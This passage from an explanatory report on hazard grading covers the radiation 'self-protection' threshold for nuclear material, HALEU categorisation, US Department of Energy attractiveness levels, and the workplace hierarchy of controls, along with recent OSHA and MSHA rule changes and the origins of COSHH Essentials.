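These are different standards, because a dose that frightens someone may do little immediate harm, and a dose that kills within weeks may leave a person able to work for hours. It is unlikely that 1 Gy per hour is the right level for all three purposes. People probably inherited a round number and found reasons for it afterwards.

### What the dose studies found

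The Los Alamos researchers estimated that someone stealing a Category I quantity of highly enriched uranium in research reactor fuel that just meets the self-protection threshold would receive a total dose of 0.5 to 1 Gy. No safety regulator would permit such a serious exposure, but it is less than a third of the Department of Energy's lethal dose and would not stop anyone during the theft. Lyman and Kuperman estimate that the fuel would need a dose rate of around 100 Gy per hour to incapacitate a thief in time, which research reactor fuel is unlikely to reach.

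In 2005 Coates and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied how radiation affects a person's ability to complete a task. According to Durán and colleagues' summary of the results, everyone who receives 25 Gy or more appears to become incapacitated within minutes. At 100 Gy per hour, a person one metre from the material would receive that dose in 15 minutes, and the Oak Ridge researchers judged that even this dose rate offers only limited self-protection. They concluded that research reactor fuel at the current threshold has no self-protection against a committed terrorist.

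The Oak Ridge study and Lyman and Kuperman's estimate both put the incapacitating level about a hundred times above the threshold. That gap is too large to be explained by uncertainty about how the human body responds to radiation, so the threshold seems too low if its purpose is to physically stop a thief.

It does not settle whether the threshold deters theft, because no dose calculation can show what a thief would fear. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, dismissed the threshold in 1982 as "a meaningless number without technical justification" and thought it useless against a serious terrorist. Denton had already advised the commissioners that the criterion was no longer appropriate. By 1979 the NRC was planning for a determined, violent and well-equipped group, and he doubted that such people would care about the dose.

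A reputation for deadly radiation probably deters some thieves, since many want money but won't risk their lives for it. But the stricter measures at Category I are meant to stop determined attackers. The fences and alarms of Category II have a good chance of stopping anyone whom 1 Gy per hour would scare away. Lowering the material from Category I to Category II therefore removes the extra protection against the attackers whom radiation is least likely to deter.

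The case for self-protection is stronger for power reactor fuel. Denton thought that even a determined group would lack the equipment to steal it without serious injury, and Durán and colleagues cite its large size and heat as well as its radiation. Oak Ridge researchers found in 2007 that the dose rate from such fuel stays near 100 Gy per hour at 0.2 m for ten years, though it is lower at 1 m. Lyman and Kuperman argue that even this fuel cannot remain incapacitating for long. If so, its bulk may provide much of the protection that regulators attribute to its radiation.

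### How the regulators replied

The NRC's replies focused more on cost than on dose. In 1979 it introduced stricter rules for sites with Category I quantities. Denton counted 23 research and test reactors licensed for such quantities, and warned that the cost of the new rules would force many of them to close. Their fuel generally gave less than 2 Gy per hour and often less than 1, so they barely qualified for the self-protection exemption, if they qualified at all. The NRC exempted these reactors from the stricter rules while it studied the matter. It called this exemption temporary, but Lyman and Kuperman found it still in force in 2002.

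Denton also noticed that some operators might run their reactors solely to keep the fuel radioactive enough for the exemption, since it would decay below the threshold during a long shutdown. The security rule thus gave operators a reason to maintain high radiation levels, although radiation safety normally aims to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

In 1984 the NRC announced that it would re-examine the technical basis of the threshold. Its staff proposed that reactors relying on the exemption also prepare a Category I protection plan to use when their fuel no longer qualified. The NRC did not adopt this proposal, but it made the reactors keep less fresh highly enriched fuel and decided that most of them should convert to low-enriched fuel. Conversion is the better remedy where it is possible, because a reactor without highly enriched uranium has no Category I uranium to protect,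 however radioactive or old its fuel is. But conversion took decades, and the threshold remained in use during that time.

After the September 2001 attacks, Lyman and Kuperman called on the NRC to finish the review it had promised. They wanted a radiation threshold high enough to disable thieves before they could complete the theft, and acknowledged that nearly all the remaining U.S. research reactors fueled with highly enriched uranium would then need Category I protection. To avoid closures, they suggested that the government pay for the upgrades if the reactors firmly committed to convert to low-enriched fuel. The NRC ordered extra security at the larger research reactors in October 2002, but the details are not public.

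By 2010 the NRC was discussing whether to raise the threshold, according to Durán and colleagues. Its copy of the IAEA table, which it last amended in 2014, still lists 1 Gy per hour.

The IAEA also kept the threshold but qualified its use. Everton and colleagues quote the 2010 draft of Revision 5, in which the IAEA asked states whose official threat includes an adversary "willing to die" to consider carefully whether to lower a material's category because its radiation is strong enough to incapacitate that adversary. The final text keeps a qualification but omits the words "willing to die".

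The compromise was awkward because the draft wording referred to incapacitating levels, while the table beside it allowed the reduction at about a hundredth of such a level. Everton and colleagues nevertheless thought that the qualification could affect security systems more than any other part of the revision, because a facility that lost the reduction might have to rebuild much of its protection. They left each state to judge whether suicidal attackers were a realistic threat, which gives a state that wants to avoid the expense some room to decide that they are not.

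### A property credited as a control

The self-protecting threshold appears to follow the principle that controls should not affect a material's hazard class, because radiation is a property of the fuel rather than an added control. The IAEA's 1989 edition lists radiation level among the factors that determine a material's potential hazard, along with its type, isotopic composition, form, dilution and quantity.

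If radiation lowers the category because it keeps thieves away, the scheme is counting a barrier as a reduction in hazard, even though the fuel contains the same uranium-235 before and after the dose rate crosses the threshold.

Irradiation also makes the uranium harder to use, because it leaves the uranium mixed with intensely radioactive waste products. This is a fair reason to grade irradiated fuel differently, and the old US rule did require that the nuclear material not be readily separable from other radioactive material. But a threshold set for this reason would be derived from the difficulty of processing the fuel, and none of the three explanations for 1 Gy per hour includes that difficulty.

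The transport rules handle a similar case better, because they allow a sealed capsule a higher activity limit only if it has passed tests. No comparable test has shown that radiation protects material against theft, and the radiation weakens every year through decay.

Irradiated fuel could also harm people nearby far more than fresh fuel if saboteurs released its contents. The 1989 edition warned that the categories might not reflect this danger and recommended that states protect facilities against sabotage whatever category of material they held. Irradiation can therefore lower a site's requirements for protection against theft while raising those for protection against sabotage.

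A clearer scheme would keep the 6 kg of uranium-235 in Category I and record its radiation as a control, with the measured dose rate and the date when it will no longer count as protection. A regulator could still accept fewer guards until that date. The rejected proposal of 1984 came close to this, because it would have made operators plan for the loss of self-protection as they would for the failure of any other safeguard. Under the clearer scheme, a regulator could also exempt a university that cannot afford Category I protection and say why, without pretending that the uranium has become less dangerous.

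### High-assay low-enriched uranium

The table's treatment of enrichment has been disputed more recently. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to no more than about 5%. Several companies are developing smaller reactors that need *high-assay low-enriched uranium* (HALEU), usually defined as enriched to between 5% and 20%.

In the table, HALEU is at most Category III below 10% enrichment and at most Category II from 10% up to 20%, so no quantity of it reaches Category I. This limit matters little while HALEU exists in small amounts for research, but more if reactors and fuel factories start to hold it by the tonne.

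The category changes abruptly at 20% enrichment. A store with 100 kg of uranium enriched to 19.9% holds 19.9 kg of uranium-235 and is in Category II. At 20%, it would hold 20 kg, only 100 g more, and be in Category I. Any table with bands has thresholds like this, but here the store could add another tonne of uranium enriched to 19.9% and stay in Category II.

Read literally, the irradiation rules can also give more enriched fuel weaker protection on either side of the 10% enrichment line. Fuel enriched to 9% moves up from Category III to Category II after use. Fuel enriched to 11% that contains 10 kg of uranium-235 starts in Category II and may move down to Category III while its radiation is above the self-protecting threshold. States are free to correct this in their own rules.

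Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) challenged the 20% line in *Science*. They define HALEU as uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%, and argue that the practical limit for weapons lies below 20%. If they are right, the table puts some weapons-usable material in a category that, at least in the United States, does not require protection capable of preventing theft. They also warn that billions of dollars in US government funding for HALEU could undermine the international system of control.

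The American Nuclear Society (2024) replied in an open letter that September. It agreed that people should keep evaluating the proliferation risks of nuclear technology, but disputed the concerns in the article. Kemp and his co-authors answered in *Nuclear News* in November. Both sides wanted the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, to evaluate the risk.

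The agency's head responded in January 2025 with *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (Hruby, 2025). She wrote that the NNSA had regularly evaluated HALEU and was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies. She named reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form as important factors, and favoured a risk-informed approach. She also wanted American reactor designs to compete well abroad. Most of the existing evaluations are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether they support the present limits.

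Hruby's list of factors is hard to reconcile with a table that keeps any quantity of HALEU below Category I. But her letter did not propose a new limit, and its main subject was the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries rather than theft. Stricter physical protection would do little to stop a government from misusing its own reactor fuel, because the government controls the guards. Inspections and export controls address that risk.

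For theft, a modest change would keep the 20% line and add a Category I quantity to the row below it. Specialists would have to agree on how large that quantity should be, which is much the same question that Kemp and the American Nuclear Society dispute. Hruby left office later in January 2025 with the outgoing administration. In September 2025 the latest edition on the IAEA's list was still Revision 5, which has no Category I quantity for uranium enriched to less than 20%.

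## Material attractiveness levels in the US Department of Energy, 1980s to 2026

In the IAEA's table, 5 kg of unirradiated plutonium is Category I whether it is solid metal or dissolved in a large tank of liquid. The US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, holds plutonium and enriched uranium in these and many other forms. If it protected them all alike, it would use guards and vault space on material that a thief could do little with. Since the 1980s it has therefore graded material by form as well as quantity.

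The *attractiveness level* grades a material's form on a five-level scale, based on how easily someone could process and handle the material to turn it into a nuclear explosive device. This definition comes from the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023), the order that set the department's rules for tracking nuclear material until August 2026.

| Level | Name | What it includes |
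|---|---|---|
| A | Weapons | Assembled weapons and test devices |
| B | Pure products | Major weapon components, ingots, metal that can be recast, other directly convertible materials |
| C | High-grade materials | Oxides, carbides and nitrates; solutions of 25 g per litre or more; fuel elements; alloys and mixtures; uranium fluorides enriched to 50% or more |
| D | Low-grade materials | Solutions of 1 to 25 g per litre; residues that need extensive reprocessing; uranium fluorides enriched to between 20% and 50%; plutonium-238, except waste |
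| E | All other materials | Highly irradiated forms; solutions below 1 g per litre; uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 (or less than 10% uranium-233), in any form and quantity |

### From level and quantity to category

The department's *Graded Safeguards Table* uses a material's attractiveness level and quantity to assign it a category from I to IV. The IAEA has three categories, and the department added Category IV. The quantities below are in kilograms, and an amount exactly on a boundary belongs to the higher category.

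| Level | Plutonium or uranium-233: I | II | III | IV | Uranium-235: I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All | None | None | None | All | None | None | None |
| B | 2 or more | 0.4 to 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Under 0.2 | 5 or more | 1 to 5 | 0.4 to 1 | Under 0.4 |
| C | 6 or more | 2 to 6 | 0.4 to 2 | Under 0.4 | 20 or more | 6 to 20 | 2 to 6 | Under 2 |
| D | None | 16 or more | 3 to 16 | Under 3 | None | 50 or more | 8 to 50 | Under 8 |
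| E | None | None | None | Any reportable amount | None | None | None | Any reportable amount |

The uranium-235 columns also apply to neptunium-237 and two isotopes of americium once a site has separated them from other material. For most of these materials, the smallest reportable amount is one gram.

Five kilograms of plutonium can fall into any of the four categories. It is Category I as metal, II as an oxide, III in residues that need extensive reprocessing, and IV in a very dilute solution. Ten kilograms of uranium-235 can also fall into any of the four, depending on its form.

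The allowance for form is uneven. Reaching Category I takes three times as much plutonium at level C as at level B, while Category II takes five times as much and Category III twice as much. If the levels measured how much less useful an oxide is than a metal, the ratio should be about the same for every category. The thresholds look more like separate judgements, each rounded to a convenient number.

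The table also has two ceilings. Level D material never reaches Category I and level E material never rises above Category IV, however much of it a site holds. (A site must separately consider *roll-up*, the possibility that an adversary could gather several smaller holdings into a larger one.)

The category then determines how strictly the site must control the material. Under the 2023 order, staff normally had to take a physical inventory of Category I and II material every two months where it was being processed and every six months where it was in storage. For Category IV, the interval was two years.

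A site could lengthen the interval for stored Category I and II material if it had extra protection, such as continuous monitoring, formidable barriers or a hazardous environment. The department thus accounted for obstacles by relaxing a control rather than changing the category, which is the sounder approach.

### Disagreements over the level

Weighing a container is usually easier than assigning an attractiveness level to its contents. In *Graded Safeguards* (1994), Wilkey of Los Alamos and Crawford of the department's security office found levels A and B mostly straightforward, but C was hard to separate from D, and D from E. Moving material down one level at these boundaries could greatly reduce the cost of protecting it. Category IV material generally needed little more protection than ordinary government property.

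The department's guidance at the time included a decision tree for choosing a level based on the material's form, concentration, enrichment and radiation. Wilkey and Crawford called its numerical limits "relatively arbitrary" and warned that applying them strictly could put a material at a higher level than was warranted. They thought assessors should understand the purpose of each level and depart from the limits when they could justify it.

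Sandia National Laboratories in 1991 and Los Alamos in 1993 each studied unused reactor fuel in which the uranium was mixed with graphite. The decision tree put both fuels at level C, but the assessors lowered them to D because of the bulk a thief would have to move and the processing the fuel would need. At level D, no amount of the fuel could be Category I. Another Los Alamos study lowered very small pieces of plutonium metal from B to C.

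All three studies lowered a level. This doesn't prove bias, because Wilkey and Crawford were writing about when a reduction is justified. But the department was short of secure storage in 1994, with weapons returning from service and no new storage buildings. Managers in that position have much more reason to commission a study that might lower a level than one that might raise it.

Wilkey and Crawford wanted more detailed guidance because large quantities of material did not match any published example. Better guidance would reduce disagreements but could not remove them. Under the 2023 order, the *Officially Designated Federal Security Authority* made the final decision and approved changes to a material's category. This official was a federal employee to whom the department had delegated responsibility for a site's security.

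This arrangement gives a quick answer and keeps the decision with the government rather than the contractor that runs the site. But the official who decides the level also accepts security risks on the department's behalf. An official willing to tolerate weaker protection for a difficult material can either accept the risk openly or decide that the material is level D, which leaves no visible risk to explain. Having somebody else decide the level would be safer.

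Charles Bathke of Los Alamos and his colleagues later tried to calculate attractiveness from physical properties, so that they could compare the materials that proposed new fuel cycles would produce. They considered theft by a terrorist group separately from misuse by a state. Two assessors who use the same calculation and data should get the same answer, but somebody still has to choose which properties count, how much each one matters and whose abilities to assume. This moves the arbitrary element from the cut-offs into the formula, where it may be harder to notice.

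### The same material under different agencies

The NRC, which regulates commercial sites, does not adjust its Category I threshold for chemical form. According to Durán and colleagues, it uses a *formula quantity*:

formula quantity = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

The formula counts uranium-235 only if the uranium is enriched to at least 20%, and a total of 5 kg or more is Category I. Five kilograms of plutonium counts as 12.5 kg, well over the limit. As an oxide, it would be Category I at a commercial plant but Category II at a Department of Energy site, because the two have different regulators.

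The difference is larger for uranium enriched to just under 20%. The IAEA's table puts the store with 100 kg enriched to 19.9% in Category II. In the department's table the material is level E, which puts the store in Category IV, even if it held a hundred times as much. At 20% enrichment, the department's table, read literally, puts the same 100 kg in Category I if it is in fuel elements and Category III if it is a fluoride, so an increase of a tenth of a percentage point can move fuel from Category IV to Category I.

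The IAEA lets a state lower self-protecting irradiated material by only one category, while the department puts highly irradiated material at level E, which can lower it by up to three. The table shows the result under each scheme for the research reactor fuel from the previous section, which contains 6 kg of highly enriched uranium-235.

| Scheme | Fresh fuel | After use, at 1.5 Gy per hour |
|---|---|---|
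| IAEA | I | II, if the state allows it |
| NRC | I | Exempt from the strictest rules as self-protecting |
| Department of Energy, with the 1 Gy per hour threshold | II | IV |
| Department of Energy, 2023 definition | II | IV only if the radiation would probably make a thief fail; otherwise II |

The last two rows differ because the department changed its definition of highly irradiated material, which in 2010 was still based on the threshold of 1 Gy per hour. Under the 1994 rules, material between about 0.15 and 1 Gy per hour was level D. The research reactor fuel would have stayed in Category IV under those rules after it decayed below 1 Gy per hour, because level D uranium reaches Category III only at 8 kg.

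By 2023 the department had dropped the number and instead defined material as highly irradiated if its radiation gave an adversary a high probability of failing. The site had to coordinate that finding with its own risk assessment. The department had known of the evidence against the old number since at least 2011, when an earlier version of the order, *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability*, listed the 2005 Oak Ridge study among its references.

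The new definition uses the right criterion, the probability that a thief will fail, and fuel at 1.5 Gy per hour would probably not meet it. But that probability comes from an analysis that outsiders are unlikely to see, whereas an inspector can check a dose rate with an instrument.

The IAEA puts used fuel from power reactors in Category II, but Durán and colleagues reported in 2010 that the department would class it as level E, Category IV. The NRC did not consider it an attractive target for theft either, but required two physical barriers around stored fuel because of the danger of sabotage.

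### Hazard or a judgement about the adversary

Wilkey and Crawford held that the level should depend only on the material itself. Continuous monitoring of a vault might justify fewer guards, but the plutonium inside would keep its level. They said the same of material stuck in pipes and process vessels, which is hard to reach but just as useful once somebody has it. They gave a clearer statement than most regulators have of the principle that a hazard class should give no credit for controls.

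However, their own account of attractiveness went beyond hazard. They based it on the effort of converting a material and on its "self-protection characteristics", which included radioactivity and mass. Converting a material is a step towards the harm, so that effort fits reasonably well in a hazard class. Mass and radioactivity mostly make theft harder, and how much harder depends on the thief. For example, a group with a lorry may be able to take a load that is too heavy for one person on foot.

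Even the effort needed to convert a material depends on who is doing the work, because a step that is routine for a skilled chemist could stop an amateur. This matters little for most of the table, because the department made one judgement about the adversary when it wrote the rows, and every site uses the result. The Q system for transport packages similarly assumes the same accident for every radionuclide.

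The 2023 definition of highly irradiated material leaves the judgement to each site. Two sites with identical fuel could assign it different attractiveness levels if they assumed different adversaries. The level might also depend on a site's own defences, because a barrier that delays a thief beside the fuel increases the thief's dose. That higher dose could lower the level enough that the barrier is no longer required, and the level would then no longer measure hazard.

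### The table after August 2026

The department cancelled the 2023 order on 5 August 2026, when it approved *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), also known as Order 470.7. The new order keeps the Graded Safeguards Table with the same levels and thresholds. These levels and thresholds were also the same in 2011 and in *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025), which had replaced the 2023 rules for one part of the department a year earlier.

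The text around the table is looser. A new footnote says that the descriptions of the levels are only examples, and that sites should add their own to their plans for controlling nuclear material. The order no longer defines "attractiveness level" or "highly irradiated" and instead refers readers to a department website for definitions of its terms. It also omits the clause on who settles disagreements about a level. The federal security official still approves each site's plan and accepts its risks, so who settles these disagreements probably won't change in practice.

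The larger change is that the department no longer sets fixed inventory intervals for each category. The official now approves a frequency for each site, so two sites with the same Category I material may check it at different intervals. The department could loosen the controls without changing the hazard scale because it had kept them separate, and anyone comparing the sites can still see that they hold material of the same category.

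The new rules apply to a laboratory only once its contract includes them, and the old requirements stay in force until then. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* shows that the laboratory made this change on 18 August. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) describes a wider programme that has revised or cancelled about 58 of the department's directives. Berkeley Lab expects that updating its own policies to match will take weeks or months.

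## The hierarchy of controls and whether procedures may replace containment, from the 1970s

Regulators who grade controls need a basis for calling one measure stricter than another. In workplace safety, the usual basis is the *hierarchy of controls*, which ranks measures by how they work. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace health, lists five ranks. The table applies them to the open vat of solvent described earlier.

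| Rank | At the vat | What has to go right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop the process that needs a solvent | Nothing |
| Substitution | Use a less toxic liquid | The new liquid must really be safer |
| Engineering controls | Enclose the vat or extract the vapour | Somebody must maintain the equipment |
| Administrative controls | Limit the time people spend near the vat | Every worker must follow the procedure on every shift |
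| Personal protective equipment | Give workers respirators | Every worker must wear one that fits and has a working filter |

NIOSH claims only that measures near the top of the hierarchy are "potentially more effective and protective". The main reason is in the last column. Administrative controls cost less than engineering controls and are quicker to introduce, but training material from the University of Washington points out that they protect nobody if people don't follow them. *The Hierarchy of Controls* (2025), a guide to choosing controls, warns that protective equipment needs constant effort and attention from workers.

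If 20 workers each put on a respirator twice a shift for 250 shifts a year, they do so 10,000 times. If they get it right 99% of the time, somebody breathes the vapour on 100 of those occasions. An enclosure around the vat does not rely on workers putting on respirators correctly.

Lapses waste most of the benefit of good equipment. US regulators give each type of respirator an *assigned protection factor*. A factor of 10 means that the wearer should breathe no more than a tenth of the concentration outside the mask. If the wearer takes it off for part of the shift:

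average exposure = outside concentration × (share of shift without mask + share with mask ÷ protection factor)

| Example of respirator | Worn all shift | Worn 99% of the shift | Worn 90% of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half mask with filters | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Full-face mask with filters | 50 | 34 | 8 |
| Full-face mask with its own pressurised air supply | 10,000 | 99 | 10 |

A worker who leaves their mask off for a tenth of the shift reduces their exposure about tenfold at best. The same limit applies to an extraction fan that stops for a tenth of the shift, but it is much easier to fit an alarm to one fan than to 20 masks.

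### The ranking in law

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most US workplaces, adopted its first respirator standards in 1971 and replaced them in 1998, according to the trade magazine ISHN. The primary objective of the current standard, *Respiratory protection*, is to prevent air contamination. Employers must do this "as far as feasible by accepted engineering control measures", such as enclosure, ventilation and less toxic materials. They must provide respirators when effective engineering controls are not feasible or are still being put in place.

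OSHA's air contaminants standard, which sets exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals, puts procedures and ventilation on the same level, ahead of protective equipment. A decision by OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA's citations, quotes the standard: "administrative or engineering controls must first be determined and implemented whenever feasible". Many of the limits are eight-hour averages, so under this wording an employer could comply by shortening the time each person is exposed.

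Britain's COSHH Regulations of 1988 required employers to prevent exposure or control it adequately and, as far as was reasonably practicable, to do so without relying on protective equipment. The 2002 version added a fuller order of priority, which closely follows the EU's Chemical Agents Directive of 1998. Work processes and engineering controls come first, then control at source, which includes ventilation and "organisational measures", and finally protective equipment, as a supplement to the other measures. British and EU law therefore also leave partly open whether ventilation ranks above procedures.

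The EU directive on carcinogens is stricter. Employers must replace a carcinogen with a safer substitute if that is technically possible, and otherwise use it in a closed system if that is technically possible. If neither is possible, they must reduce exposure to the lowest level they can technically achieve.

### How much effort is enough

Most departures from the ranking depend on the words "feasible" and "reasonably practicable". OSHAcademy's *"Feasible" Controls* explains that OSHA considers both technical and economic feasibility. A control is technically feasible if the know-how exists and has a reasonable chance of reducing exposure. In a 1981 case about a cotton dust standard, the US Supreme Court held that "feasible" means capable of being done, and that OSHA did not have to show that the benefits of such a standard outweighed its costs.

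Advice to employers can be looser, as in *The Hierarchy of Controls*, which tells them to consider whether a control is cost-effective, recognised in their industry and not too burdensome to workers. Each criterion is sensible, but together they give a reluctant employer several reasons to choose a procedure over an enclosure.

The phrase "reasonably practicable" explicitly allows for cost. Under a 1949 English judgment about a death in a coal mine, an employer may omit a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The European Commission challenged Britain's use of the phrase in its general safety law and lost in 2007.

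Suppose an enclosure costs £40,000 and the factory uses the vat for one hour a month. A British employer could argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate and use a movable extraction hood and respirators instead. If the solvent were a carcinogen, that argument would fail under the EU directive, which requires enclosure wherever it is technically possible.

### When a lower rank may stand in

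Maintenance is the clearest case where containment cannot be relied on, because a fitter often has to open the enclosure that protects everyone else. The EU carcinogens directive lets employers use protective clothing and respirators for such work if they expect a significant rise in exposure and have exhausted the technical measures. They must consult the workers, keep the exposure as short as possible and not let it become permanent. After an accident, only people doing repairs or other necessary work may enter the affected area, and they must wear protective equipment.

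Some jobs allow no containment. Mercer and Wheeler, in *Prioritizing Exposure Controls*, give the example of stripping paint from alloy wheels with dichloromethane, a toxic solvent. They recommend a chemical protective suit, gloves, goggles and a respirator, along with local extraction and automation of the task. The protective equipment, though lower in the hierarchy, makes up for the missing enclosure but does not excuse the employer from using other engineering controls.

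COSHH Essentials and OSHA's 2016 silica standard for construction also relax some requirements for short tasks, the first with a 15-minute rule and the second with a four-hour limit. Under the OSHA standard's table of tasks and controls, a worker cutting masonry with a handheld power saw must use one that feeds water to the blade. Outdoors, the worker needs no respirator for up to four hours a shift, but needs one with a protection factor of at least 10 for longer work or for any work indoors. An employer who fully follows the table doesn't have to measure the dust.

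Employers may also use lower-ranked controls until better ones are ready. OSHA's *Hazard Prevention and Control* advises employers to use interim controls while they develop longer-term solutions. But the respirator standard doesn't limit how long employers may rely on respirators while engineering controls "are being instituted". The Teamsters union's guide *Respiratory Protection* says employers too often use respirators as a permanent solution.

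Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employer can get a permanent variance from a standard by showing that its own methods keep workers just as safe. An employer that cannot comply in time, for instance because equipment is unavailable, can get a temporary variance if it takes all available steps to protect workers in the meantime and has a programme for complying. A temporary variance lasts at most a year and can be renewed no more than twice.

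Some rules exclude a particular procedure. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) drafted a silica dust rule that made engineering controls the primary measure and allowed administrative controls as a supplement, but did not accept rotating miners between jobs. A job might expose one miner to an average of 100 micrograms per cubic metre over a shift. If two miners each do that job for half the shift and spend the rest in clean air, each averages 50. Both then meet a limit of 50, but the mine has removed no dust and has exposed twice as many people.

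### How the ranks perform in use

If the hierarchy ranked controls only by how much they achieve when they work, the evidence for it would be weak. Noise allows a comparison because researchers have tested both quieter machines and hearing protection. *Interventions to prevent occupational noise-induced hearing loss* (Tikka et al., 2017), a Cochrane systematic review of 29 studies, found no controlled studies of engineering controls. In 107 uncontrolled cases, new equipment, barriers and similar changes made machinery 11 to 20 decibels quieter. Hearing protection reduced exposure by about 20 decibels on average in four small studies with 57 participants.

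Earplugs do as well as engineering controls on those figures, at least while people wear them properly. But two randomised trials with 140 participants found that earplugs blocked 8.6 decibels more when somebody had shown the wearers how to insert them, about a sevenfold difference in sound energy. The figures fit the usual argument for the hierarchy, which rests more on reliability than on maximum performance, but they cannot establish it without controlled studies of engineering controls.

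Luong Thanh and colleagues (2016) reviewed 14 studies with 2,052 participants in *Behavioural interventions to promote workers' use of respiratory protective equipment*, another Cochrane review. They found that education and training had no considerable effect on how often or how correctly people used respirators. They rated this evidence as very low in quality, so better training might still work. However, OSHA says its protection factors hold only if the employer runs an effective programme of training, fit testing and maintenance, and these results give some reason to doubt that the training is always effective.

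### Objections to a rigid ranking

Ventilation can fail too, and often nobody notices. Jones and Nicas later tested control banding against workplace data that included poorly working ventilation. HSE's *A step by step guide to COSHH assessment* (2004) describes a hypothetical car factory whose in-house assessment team cannot tell whether an extraction system keeps exposure below the limit and has to ask a specialist. Because a worker at least knows whether he is wearing a mask, a neglected hood may protect people less than a well-run respirator programme.

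This is a good argument against giving credit for equipment merely because an employer has installed it. To address the problem, British law requires a thorough examination and test of extraction systems at least every 14 months. Repairing one hood also restores protection for everybody near it, whereas a respirator programme has to work for each person separately.

Cost is a harder objection to answer. A small firm may be able to introduce a procedure immediately but need a year to pay for an enclosure, and requiring only the enclosure would leave workers unprotected for that year. Regulators can instead require the procedure immediately and the enclosure by a fixed date, as a temporary variance does.

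Critics also point out that good protection usually combines several levels of the hierarchy. Mercer and Wheeler show this with CHAP, a free banding tool from Toronto Metropolitan University. Even its lowest tier combines general ventilation with training, housekeeping, gloves and safety glasses, and its highest includes measures from every level. OSHA likewise recommends combining controls where no single method is enough, and warns that a control can create a new hazard, as when hearing protection makes a reversing alarm hard to hear.

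Employers can combine measures without abandoning the ranking, and can still be required to explain why they left out an enclosure. The ranking works best as a default that puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to rely on people's behaviour.

### American changes in 2025 and 2026

On 1 July 2025 OSHA proposed to loosen the respirator rules in its standards for asbestos, lead, benzene and other substances, while keeping the general duty to try engineering controls first. According to Jenner & Block's *OSHA Advisory Committee Raises Concerns Over Agency's Respirator Standard Overhaul* (2026), the agency argued that it was removing duplicate obligations without reducing protection. In its asbestos proposal, OSHA also called some provisions unnecessarily prescriptive and outdated by newer technology.

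One proposal would drop the requirement for HEPA filters, which stop at least 99.97% of very fine test particles. The common N95 filter stops at least 95%. The difference matters less with a half mask, which may let in a tenth of the outside concentration anyway. A full-face mask with a protection factor of 50 should let in no more than 2%, but an N95 filter that passed 5% would exceed that even with a perfect seal. The American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA) objected that certified filters do not all protect equally well against very fine particles, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Seeks to Weaken Respirator Protections for Workers*.

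A separate proposal would end compulsory medical evaluations for about 2.7 million people who wear N95-type masks or loose-fitting powered respirators. OSHA expects the change to save employers $81 million a year and says that 2% or fewer of workers fail the screening. The saving is about $30 per worker, or at least $1,500 for each person who fails. Whether the screening is worth that much depends on how many of the people who fail would have been harmed by a respirator. IBTimes UK reports that OSHA calls the screening's ability to detect that risk "unproven".

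OSHA's construction advisory committee voted five to four against dropping the evaluations. AIHA's *14 OSHA Rulemaking Records Reopen After Advisory Committee Recommendations* (2026) reports that the committee also wanted to keep HEPA filters for asbestos, lead and three other substances, but supported using the general standard to decide when workers need respirators for nine substances. The proposals were still not final at the end of October 2026, when 28 Democrats in Congress asked OSHA to withdraw them.

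MSHA's 2024 silica rule has not taken effect as planned. A federal appeals court suspended compliance in April 2025, and MSHA continued to enforce its older standards. On 10 November 2026 the agency proposed a looser version. Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026) reports that the exposure limit would stay at 50 micrograms per cubic metre.

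WKYU's *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (2026) reports that mines would be able to test against that limit as often as they thought necessary instead of every quarter. Only samples taken by government inspectors could lead to a fine, and only if they reached about 60 micrograms, 21% above the limit. MSHA estimates that less testing and fewer medical examinations would save operators $28.7 million a year, and the Department of Labor calls the changes "risk-based improvements".

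Barab (2026) notes in *MSHA Silica Proposal*, a critical account in his workplace safety newsletter, that inspectors generally visit coal mines four times a year and other mines twice. Dust controls could fail between visits without penalty, even if the operator's own samples showed the failure. Sisk reports in *Black Lung Activists Hope That 'Reforms Are Imminent'* that the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, which represents miners, found that MSHA was sampling only half of active coal mines for silica and that 17% of those sampled exceeded the 2024 limit. MSHA scheduled a public hearing on the proposal for 15 December 2026.

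## COSHH Essentials and the hazard classes behind it, from 1998

The hierarchy of controls ranks measures, but an employer still has to decide how strict a measure each job needs. In Britain in the 1990s, the official method was to compare the concentration of a chemical in workplace air with its occupational exposure limit. Few small firms could do this, so in 1999 HSE published a simpler method, COSHH Essentials. It starts from the warnings on a chemical's label and leads to one of four control approaches.

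### Too many chemicals and too few limits

In 1998 Britain had exposure limits for about 600 substances, while the European inventory of commercial chemicals listed more than 100,000. Russell, Maidment and colleagues, who worked for HSE and helped to design the new method, give these figures in *An Introduction to a UK Scheme to Help Small Firms* (1998). The limits generally covered the most widely used substances. For the rest, official guidance recommended that employers work out their own standards, which few small firms had the expertise to do.

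Even the existing limits had little influence. HSE commissioned a telephone survey of 1,000 managers at workplaces that used chemicals, most of them with ten employees or fewer. *Industry's Perception and Use of Occupational Exposure Limits* (Topping, Williams and Devine, 1998) reports that 65% of managers in the broader of the survey's two samples knew of no legal requirements for workplaces using chemicals. Only 19% had a real understanding of exposure limits.

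More people claimed to understand the limits, so the interviewers tested them with ten statements, two of which were made up. The managers rated how well each statement fitted, out of 10. One of the false statements, that a limit identifies a level at which there may be casualties, scored an average of 7.6, compared with 8.4 for the best description.

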